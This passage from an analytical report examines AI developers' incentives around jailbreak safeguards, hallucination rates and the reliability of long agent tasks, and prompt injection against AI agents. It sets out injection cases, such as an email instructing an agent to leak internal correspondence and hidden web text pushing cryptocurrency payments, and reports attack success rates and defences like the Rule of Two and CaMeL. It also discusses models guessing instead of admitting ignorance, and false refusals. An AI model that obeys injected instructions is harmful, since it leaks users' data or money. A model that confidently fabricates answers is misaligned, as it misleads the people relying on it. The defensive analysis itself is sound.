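Anthropic complied but objected the same day. It argued that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Government testers, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours on red-teaming without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

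On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and by June 30 it had lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained the extra classifier that blocks the reported technique. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after this change and agreed that both were extremely strong.

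The order of events helps separate the motives. Anthropic built most of the safeguards before the directive, so the directive can't explain them. Anthropic may still have expected scrutiny, since it had been working with the government for weeks on an executive order about advanced AI. The extra classifier came after the directive and blocks what Anthropic considered routine defensive work. The government pushed the company to go further than it thought safety required, and programmers got more false refusals as a result.

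Part of the dispute was about how much a single jailbreak matters, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how much further it takes someone than existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
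- Ease of weaponization: how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

If Anthropic's description is right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two criteria. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a standard that would have kept its product on sale, but the criteria seem sensible anyway. More importantly, the outline gives no score at which a company should withdraw a model or a government should step in.

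### Safety frameworks as a motive

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that link a model's safeguards to its dangerous abilities, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under these frameworks, a company tests whether a new model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

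These promises seem to have had some effect. Timm and colleagues trace the strongest current safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Those were the first models for which Anthropic and OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards that their frameworks require for biological weapons. Each company did so as a precaution, without having established that its model was dangerous enough to need them.

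But each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did with their promises to pause. The safeguards have lasted better than those promises, perhaps because a safeguard uses computing power and loses some customer goodwill, while a company that paused could lose its place in the market.

Companies also decide for themselves whether a safeguard is good enough. OpenAI's framework may have led it to spend a lot on GPT-5.6's safeguards, but it didn't make OpenAI wait until those safeguards could stop the UK AI Security Institute's experts.

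Companies sometimes fix weaknesses that no customer would notice. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, describes tests of an unreleased model with its biology classifiers switched off. An early version rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Every version with the full safeguards had already refused them, so OpenAI was repairing a backup layer. It made the repair in the three weeks between the start of SecureBio's tests and the model's release.

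Companies can also relax their safeguards after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to the same biology questions over time. In early November, the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Such a change may mean that the safeguard has become more accurate. But a company under pressure from biologists could also relax its safeguards too much, which is a good reason to keep testing models after release.

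### Telling the motives apart

GAO thinks developers' incentives mainly favour improving performance over addressing security problems such as malicious use. That fits DeepSeek well, and Google and xAI outside biology. It doesn't fit Anthropic's launch of Fable 5, where the company accepted a worse product for many customers before the government forced it to act.

Companies may go beyond what users ask for because of their values, since Anthropic's founders worried about catastrophic risks from the start. But a company without such worries might do the same to protect its reputation or avoid government intervention. Large customers may also ask for more than ordinary users do. Artificial Analysis launched its safety index to help buyers choose models, and began with the harms that its industry partners considered most worrying. It developed the index's list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft,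 supported by two dozen other organisations. A bank, for example, may pay for a model that is better at refusing requests for bomb-making instructions, to avoid bad publicity. But the index tests only common attack techniques, so it gives developers little reason to stop the most skilled attackers.

It should become easier to test whether fear of government leads companies to go beyond what users ask for. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the US government has expanded its testing of unreleased models to include Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. If companies are responding to government attention, Google's and xAI's safeguards should improve in the areas that officials test and could weaken again if officials lose interest, whereas a company that acts on its values should keep its safeguards even if officials lose interest.

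Reputation should matter most where the public can see the results. If Google and xAI improve in FAR.AI's five domains but remain easy to jailbreak for equally serious harms that no leaderboard covers, they are probably protecting their image. Testers could also privately report similar jailbreaks to a developer and tell it which half, chosen at random, they would eventually publish. If the developer fixed that half much faster, publicity would be an important motive. If it fixed both halves equally fast, the result would be harder to interpret, because the developer might care about safety or might fear that any jailbreak will leak.

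The most direct evidence is inside the companies. Before a launch, someone decides how strict the classifiers should be, probably using estimates of how many customers each setting would annoy. Records of the stricter settings a company considered and its stated reasons for rejecting them would show where it stopped and why. An outside funder could ask to see these records before paying for the next improvement.

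## Hallucination and reliability

Hallucinations and everyday mistakes mostly harm the customer, and they happen without an attacker, so a company that wants to keep its customers has good reason to fix them. If companies stop working on even these problems too early, the main reason can't be that the harm falls on outsiders.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

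Kalai and colleagues trace errors like this to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Unlike spelling, birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn, so it may learn what a birthday looks like without learning one that appears only once in the text. They extend a proof from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

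This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would have little commercial value. In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful and could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think this often fails because of how the field scores its tests. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

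Suppose a model is sure to get 60 of a test's 100 questions right, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 20% chance of being right. If wrong answers lose no points, the model will score 68 on average by guessing and 60 by admitting it doesn't know. Guessing raises the average score whenever there is any chance of being right, so a developer who wants a high score will train the model to guess.

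If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesses gain 8 points and lose 32, so the guessing model scores 36 and the model that abstains still scores 60. In general, if a wrong answer loses k points and a guess is right with probability p, guessing scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Answering is therefore worthwhile when the probability of being right is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

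The penalty for a wrong answer also varies between customers. A wrong suggestion for a party game does almost no harm, while a wrong drug dose may do far more harm than nine right answers do good. Kalai and colleagues therefore want tests to state the penalty in each question, so that one model can learn to guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high.

### How often leading models guess

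*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced Artificial Analysis's test of this behaviour. The test has 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models can't search the web and are told that not answering is better than answering wrongly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of all answers are false.

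In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its wrong answers made up about 5% of the test. The published scores imply that Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong, and Argon got 48% right and 2% wrong. The table shows how these three models would score with different penalties if they gave the same answers. Artificial Analysis uses a penalty of 1, and the other rows are calculated from its rounded figures.

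| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Opus 5.5 is the best model for a customer who can discard bad answers without loss, and Argon is the best for one who can tolerate only a few. With a penalty of 9, a customer would do better with a model that never answered than with Opus 5.5.

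The exact rates depend on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% for Argon on an earlier version of the test. A low rate also doesn't make a model useful. In Artificial Analysis' September leaderboard, *All evaluations*, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model far less capable than the leaders.

### Why the models that guess still sell

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on Artificial Analysis's overall index, even though that index includes the hallucination test. Argon was at first limited to selected users but later reached the ordinary Gemini app, where Google replaced it with Neon in November (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). So ordinary customers have been using products that differ greatly in how often they guess, and there is no sign that the market has settled on one standard.

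Part of the explanation is that customers rarely use models under the test's conditions. They ask easier questions and let the model search the web. Guessing can even be useful in programming, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it argued that made-up facts are never acceptable but that failed attempts at new code can be worthwhile.

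Reducing hallucinations can also make a product worse in ways that customers notice. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a realistic ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with the best ability they found in the literature, the loss was about 28%. They call this loss a "utility tax" and write that companies are often unwilling to accept it. Two of the three work at Google, which may have accepted some of it, since Argon got 5 percentage points fewer questions right than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the earlier version of the test.

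They suggest that a model should give its uncertain answers but indicate how uncertain each one is, as a good doctor separates a diagnosis from a hunch. This would keep much of the useful information, but it only works if the stated uncertainty varies from answer to answer, since customers would soon ignore a warning attached to everything.

The tax doesn't fully explain OpenAI's position. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut the hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, so a large improvement was possible without losing accuracy. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same revised test. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the problem, because the 2025 paper on guessing had four authors, three of whom worked there.

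OpenAI treats a low hallucination rate as a selling point. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, a few hours later, 2%. That figure and Artificial Analysis's come from different tests, so a customer who sees 2% in one place and 51% in another can't easily tell which is closer to their own experience. This is another case of the used-car problem, which is worse for hallucinations because a user who could spot the false answer often wouldn't have needed to ask.

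Customers are more likely to complain about flaws they can see. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, partly because the model often fails to work out what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to prioritise making the next models "nice to work with". That may reduce some mistakes, but a model that is pleasant to use can still fabricate information, such as court cases.

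### Long jobs

A small error rate matters more when an AI agent must complete many steps in a row. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the job, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To finish 99% of such jobs, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.99% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the agent never fixes its own mistakes. Real agents often do fix them, so 37% is too pessimistic for an agent that checks its work well.

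METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures software tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them, not by the number of steps. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task length at which a model is expected to succeed 50% or 80% of the time. In March 2026 the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR published its latest update in November. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also includes a warning that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can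 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The week-long figure is presumably for METR's usual 50% success rate.

Few businesses would keep an employee who failed half their assignments. Models can complete only much shorter tasks at an 80% success rate than at 50%. In 2025, GPT-5 could do tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. If the same ratio holds today, a model that can do a 40-hour task half the time can do a seven-hour task 80% of the time.

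METR's chart stops at 80%, but a simple calculation gives an idea of what happens above that. It assumes that an AI model has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of work and completes 40-hour tasks half the time.

| Success rate wanted | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

Going by GPT-5, these figures are probably too generous, since the simple model predicts 13 hours at 80% and GPT-5's ratio gives seven.

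By the same calculation, raising success on a task of fixed length from 90% to 99% requires about a tenfold increase in the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the increase will take about a year. Customers may therefore get much higher reliability from general progress, even if nobody funds reliability research specifically. The trend was slower when METR began measuring it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

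But this progress is in software, where results are fairly easy to check. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

### Who will pay for very high reliability

Some industries expect far more than 99%. American and European aviation regulators want any system failure that would crash an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one per billion flight hours or less. Software failure rates are hard to estimate, so instead of applying this number directly to software, regulators require stricter development and checking where a fault would have worse consequences. Medical devices have no single figure. Manufacturers have to assess how likely and how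 serious each harm would be, and justify the risk that remains.

Most offices would be very happy with an AI agent that made one disastrous mistake per million hours, but that rate would be a thousand times worse than the aviation target. Whether an AI company tries to lower that rate depends on how much the improvement is worth to its customers.

An insurer that uses AI to process a million claims a year and loses $200 on each mistake would save $1.8 million a year by going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy. Going from there to 99.99% would save another $180,000 a year, and going to 99.999% would save $18,000 more. Each step is worth a tenth as much as the last, so the insurer would soon stop paying for them unless they also got much cheaper. It could also hire people to check the claims, which limits what it would pay for a better model.

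If each mistake cost $2 million, the same step to 99.999% would be worth $180 million. Buyers are therefore likely to pay for very high reliability where a single mistake is very expensive for them and a person can't cheaply catch it in time. Large automated payments and industrial equipment control seem like good candidates. Email and most programming don't, since users can tolerate the mistakes or find them by testing. Medicine and law are in between, because mistakes hurt the patient or client first, and the hospital or law firm pays mainly if someone sues.

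For most ordinary uses, it isn't clear that companies stop working on hallucination too early. A customer who knowingly prefers a cheap model that makes a few mistakes to an expensive one that makes almost none is probably right, and a grant to remove those last mistakes would be a poor use of charitable money. The case for charitable funding is stronger where customers can't see the mistakes.

### What companies publish about it

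Published research gives some idea of where companies look for such mistakes. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers covered high-stakes areas, such as medicine, finance and hallucinations, but the share for universities was only slightly higher, at 6%.

Companies seem more willing to publish on hallucinations in general than on their effects in medical settings. About 0.6% of company papers dealt with medical settings, compared with 1.5% of university papers.

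The data stop in March 2025, before any of the models in the tables above existed. Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and they left out the safety documents that companies release with their models, where much of the testing for hallucinations now appears. The 4% is therefore a poor estimate of what companies do today. Strauss and colleagues' complaint about access still applies, because companies hold the records of how their products fail in real use and outside researchers can rarely see them.

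### Rare and expensive mistakes

Good average reliability limits how often an agent can make catastrophic errors. If it fails at one task in 10,000, it can't cause a disaster more often than that. But this limit is too loose to be very reassuring, because the failure rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are.

Suppose agent A fails once in 1,000 tasks, and each failure costs $10. Agent B fails once in 10,000 tasks. One in a hundred of B's failures costs $1 million, and the rest are harmless. A's failures cost an average of one cent per task, and B's cost one dollar. A firm that tried each agent on 10,000 tasks would see about ten failures from A and one from B, with only a 1% chance of seeing B's disaster. It would naturally buy B, even though B's failures cost a hundred times as much on average. It might also stop checking B's work, since the checks almost never find anything.

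This is a product-grade failure as well as an adversarial-grade one, because the firm itself may lose the million dollars. Customers would pay to avoid it if they knew about it, but no single customer has enough data to find out, though the AI company might. To show with 95% confidence that disasters happen less than once in a billion hours, the company would need about 3 billion hours without one, which a million agents working around the clock would complete in about four months. It would have to recognise every disaster, including those its customers never reported, and leave the model unchanged throughout. In September 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according to Artificial Analysis.

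## Prompt injection and the security of AI agents

A disaster that happens by accident once in a million tasks may never affect a particular customer, but an attacker can try to cause it on purpose. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company. If a firm's AI agent reads email, anyone who can email the firm can try to give the agent instructions.

Prompt injection may change who pays for protection against skilled attackers. A successful attack usually harms the customer. If businesses start choosing agents partly by how well they resist attack, AI companies could reach the adversarial-grade standard for prompt injection without outside funding.

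### One stream of text

Engineers usually try to keep a program's commands apart from the data it handles. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) says that a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an email as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to trust some more than others, but the model may still confuse them. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the firm Pillar Security, says that no mechanism reliably enforces these boundaries (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

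Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to send the firm's recent internal correspondence to a stranger. The agent should treat the instruction as part of the text it is summarising, because obeying it would leak the firm's data.

Training the agent to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work, because people often want it to follow those instructions. For example, a programmer may ask it to install software by following the steps on a web page. The agent then has to judge which instructions on the page serve the programmer's purpose, and it can judge wrongly.

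A chatbot that fell for a prompt injection would give a bad answer, whereas an agent may send data or make a payment for the attacker. The attacks are also easy to repeat. Anthropic points out that one hostile web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are.

### Customer as victim, customer as attacker

| | Prompt injection | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
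| Who attacks | An outsider who plants text where the agent will read it | The user |
| Who usually loses | The customer | Other people |
| What a stronger defence does for the customer | Protects their data and money | Little, and it may block harmless requests |
| Whether banning the account helps | Rarely, since it belongs to the victim | Often |
| Who has a reason to pay | The customer | Governments, and developers who fear a scandal |

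How much a customer would pay for better protection depends on the losses it would prevent. Suppose a firm's agents read 10 million outside documents a year, one in 100,000 contains an attack, and each successful attack costs the firm $50,000. If attacks succeed 3.1% of the time, as single attempts did against GPT-5.6 Sol in the Gray Swan tests, the firm loses about $155,000 a year. At Claude Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, it loses $10,000. The firm should be willing to pay up to $145,000 a year for that lower rate, but only another $9,000 to reduce it to 0.02%.

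If the number of attacks stays constant, each improvement is worth less to the customer than the one before, as with hallucination. But if criminals find that attacking agents is profitable and send 100 times as many attacks, the last improvement becomes worth $900,000 a year. Demand for security could therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly after a wave of thefts.

Some losses fall on people other than the customer firm. A hijacked agent might leak a client's medical records or send scams to the firm's contacts. The firm has less reason to prevent these harms, just as Varian's computer owners wouldn't pay a dollar to protect Amazon. Prompt injection therefore creates an externality too, though a smaller one than misuse does.

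### How resistant current models are

The Gray Swan benchmark began with a public competition to find attacks on leading models. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. The benchmark's 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, which the agent operates by looking at a screen and clicking. The organisers chose 1,130 submitted attacks that tended to work on more than one model.

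In July 2026, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks against it within 15 attempts, at 2.0%, followed by Mythos 5 at 2.6%. The Decoder gives 2.8% for Fable 5. The best result from another company was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0%, hardly better than the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The rates for Terra and Luna, two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, were higher, at 30.4% and 43.9%. A business that picks Terra or Luna to save money may not realise that the model is also less secure.

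Anthropic published these comparisons and has an interest in their results. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so that part of the method doesn't seem to favour Claude. The use of a fixed set of attacks is a bigger weakness, because defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

Anthropic therefore also uses adaptive attackers. The table shows in how many scenarios their attacks succeeded at least once. Both models used extended thinking, in which they reason at length before acting.

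| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the first two settings, the safeguards are probes that check incoming material for injected instructions. The browser tests used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

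Anthropic released these two models about two months apart, so this is fast progress. It looks even faster when measured from Opus 4.6, which was released in February. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface had a 78.6% success rate, or 57.1% with safeguards, which corresponds to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If the test was the same, Anthropic went from 11 broken scenarios to one in less than six months.

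A low average success rate can include a scenario with much higher risk. On the graphical interface, 0.54% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, and all of those successes were in a single scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked. A customer whose work resembles that scenario faces a risk of roughly 7.5% per attempt, and most other customers may face almost none.

The perfect browser score also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If attackers could break one scenario in 50, a test of 129 scenarios would still give a perfect score about 7% of the time. Ten attempts per scenario isn't many, although they came from professional red-teamers. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models, and one that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. In other ways the tests were harsher than real life, because real attackers usually don't know how a firm has set up its agent,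 and they risk detection with each attempt.

### Why one score isn't enough

Small changes to a test can reverse its results. With extended thinking on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less often in coding (7.0%, compared with 17.4% with it off) but more often in the browser (31.5%, compared with 17.8%). Mythos 5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in the browser tests, attacks on Mythos 5 alone succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5.

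The Mythos result also shows that a new model can be more vulnerable than its predecessor. VentureBeat reported a rate of 5.9% for the earlier Mythos Preview in the same browser tests, so the unprotected model got much worse between versions. Auto mode stopped every attack on Mythos 5, but a customer whose browser agent lacked such safeguards might have been worse off after upgrading.

One remedy is to change a single test condition at a time and let the attacker adapt. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method of this kind, based on a study of 14 models. A buyer could use such tests to learn whether a bad result comes from the model, its reasoning setting or the tools around it.

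Companies also choose what to disclose. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. OpenAI published more for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat. It reports higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content, which are the rates that matter to a firm using agents.

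The improvement has mostly continued in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks through graphical interfaces.

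Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may be very resistant to prompt injection too. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Carbon, which implies that the attacks in every other known benchmark failed. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from showing that they work.

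Public challenges give some idea of what ordinary attackers can do. Simon Willison, an open-source developer, describes one in which people emailed an agent running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. But in Anthropic's own tests, skilled attackers often succeeded against the same model when it was using a graphical interface.

### Limiting what an agent can do

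Better training makes an agent less likely to obey an attacker. A second approach assumes that it will sometimes obey, and limits the damage.

An agent is most dangerous when it has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to material that an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then make the agent find the data and send it out. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of these in any session that doesn't require human approval.

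A firm could apply this rule to the manager's email agent, for example by letting it read all the email but send a message only after a person has checked it. The agent could then follow the instructions in the hostile message without leaking anything. This protection doesn't depend on how clever the attack is, as long as the software that enforces the limits works.

The rule is easy to explain, but it restricts useful work. Many businesses want an agent because it can read a customer's message, look up the account and reply. They can require a person to approve each reply, but someone who has to approve 200 a day will probably stop reading them.

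Fogel calls the rule and the trifecta helpful guides, not complete defences, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the three properties. An agent that can't communicate with anyone could still delete the files it has access to. Lists of approved commands can also fail. Fogel said that in some attacks, the commands the attacker needed were already on the list.

CaMeL, a research design from 2025, goes further by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. An invented assistant shows how such a separation can work in principle:

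1. The user asks it to send the total from a supplier's latest invoice to the firm's accountant.
2. A planning model, which sees only this request, writes out the steps: find the invoice, extract the total, and send it to the accountant's address in the firm's directory.
3. A second model reads the invoice. It can't use any tools, and can only return a number.
4. Ordinary software carries out the plan and rejects anything from the second model that isn't a number.

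A hostile sentence in the invoice can't add a step or change the recipient, because the planning model never reads it. This guarantee is much stronger than a low attack success rate because it holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet, provided the software has no flaws and the user's request is genuine.

But the promise covers only the assistant's actions, not the accuracy of the information it handles. The invoice could still contain a false total, which the assistant would send to the accountant. The assistant also can't carry out a request like "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", because the planning model would need to read the email to write the steps. More tools and more flexible plans would let the assistant do more, but each addition would need its own rules about what outside text may influence.

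A firm has to decide whether the protection is worth the lost work. Suppose the firm with 10 million documents also runs a million tasks a year, each worth $1, and that a strict separation would prevent all its losses from attacks but make 5% of the tasks impossible. The separation would cost $50,000 a year. That is worthwhile if 3.1% of attacks succeed against the firm's model, because the separation would then save $155,000, but not if only 0.2% succeed, because it would then save $10,000.

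Better training can therefore reduce the demand for stronger guarantees. The firm's choice is reasonable while attacks are rare and losses are small. It would be a bad choice for an agent that controls industrial equipment, where one successful attack could hurt many people who had no say in the decision.

### Can anyone solve it?

In December 2025 OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. When Opus 5 came out the following July, the same outlet suggested that Anthropic might have solved it for browsers, but noted that the rate of successful attacks was zero only with auto mode on. Fogel said in June that the problem remained unsolved at the architectural level.

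These views are compatible, because a company can make successful attacks very rare without being able to promise that the next attack will fail. When improved safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. Willison agrees that the companies' training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against any system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

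How much this matters depends partly on how many people are attempting these attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for attacking agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). These reports are good evidence that criminals see an opportunity, but they don't show how often the attacks succeed.

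Researchers have also broken the security of commercial products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that did so within about ten days in July. One team, at Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

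These were demonstrations rather than actual thefts. The Manifold case also shows the limits of the success rates above. The flaw was in the extension, so a more resistant model wouldn't have fixed it. A buyer needs the whole product to be secure, but most published tests concentrate on the model.

Actual losses are much harder to count, because firms that notice an attack may prefer not to disclose it. That makes it difficult for customers to judge what protection is worth, or for insurers to price it.

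### Whether this also prevents misuse

If the same work stopped both hijackers and malicious users, businesses that wanted secure agents would also be paying for everyone's protection against misuse. Some evidence suggests that the same work does help with both. Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested and was also the most resistant to injection on the Gray Swan benchmark. Haiku 5.5 also improved on both. It refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and 82.6% of harmful requests in computer-use tests, up from 58.9%.

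Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on injection, but it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models in Anthropic's agent tests. It also helped more than any of the others with security tasks that were legitimate or dual-use (useful to both attackers and defenders). Haiku 5.5 refused more harmful computer-use requests than Opus 5.5 but was less resistant to injection on the Gray Swan benchmark. These tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, so they don't show what a malicious user could get from those products.

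Resisting prompt injection and refusing malicious requests are different skills. To resist injection, a model has to recognise that an instruction comes from someone with no right to give it. A malicious user has that right, so the model has to decide whether the task itself is acceptable. A model could resist every injection and still write malware for any user who asked.

Some work on prompt injection also helps defend against misuse by users. The same red-teamers can search for both kinds of weakness, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions might stop a malicious user as well as a hijacker. These shared tools could make misuse defences cheaper to build, but the company would still need a reason to use them against its own customers.

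### Signs that the market is working

Sellers advertise resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists it among the model's improvements, along with running costs 40% below those of Opus 5. Anthropic has also kept making its tests harder. It dropped an earlier benchmark on which its models had reached nearly perfect scores, though it could have kept advertising them.

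There is much less evidence that customers wait for secure agents or pay extra for them. Fogel thinks most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them, which suggests that few are waiting. Haiku 5.5 is much more resistant to prompt injection than Haiku 4.5, yet its tokens cost 90% less for requests of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic may expect the extra security to win business, or the methods it developed for its expensive models may simply cost little to reuse.

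If buyers care a lot about security, the tenfold gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in July is harder to explain, because it should have driven customers away from OpenAI or forced it to improve quickly. Perhaps it did, as OpenAI has released newer models since then. Running the Gray Swan benchmark and a new adaptive test on GPT-6.2 Astra, and on each company's cheapest model, would show whether other companies are catching up with Anthropic.

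Contracts would be even better evidence if they set a maximum attack success rate under independent testing, or required compensation when an agent follows an outsider's instructions. Such terms would give developers a direct reason to improve security beyond what buyers can see. A few large banks could have a big effect by demanding them, since other customers would get the same model.

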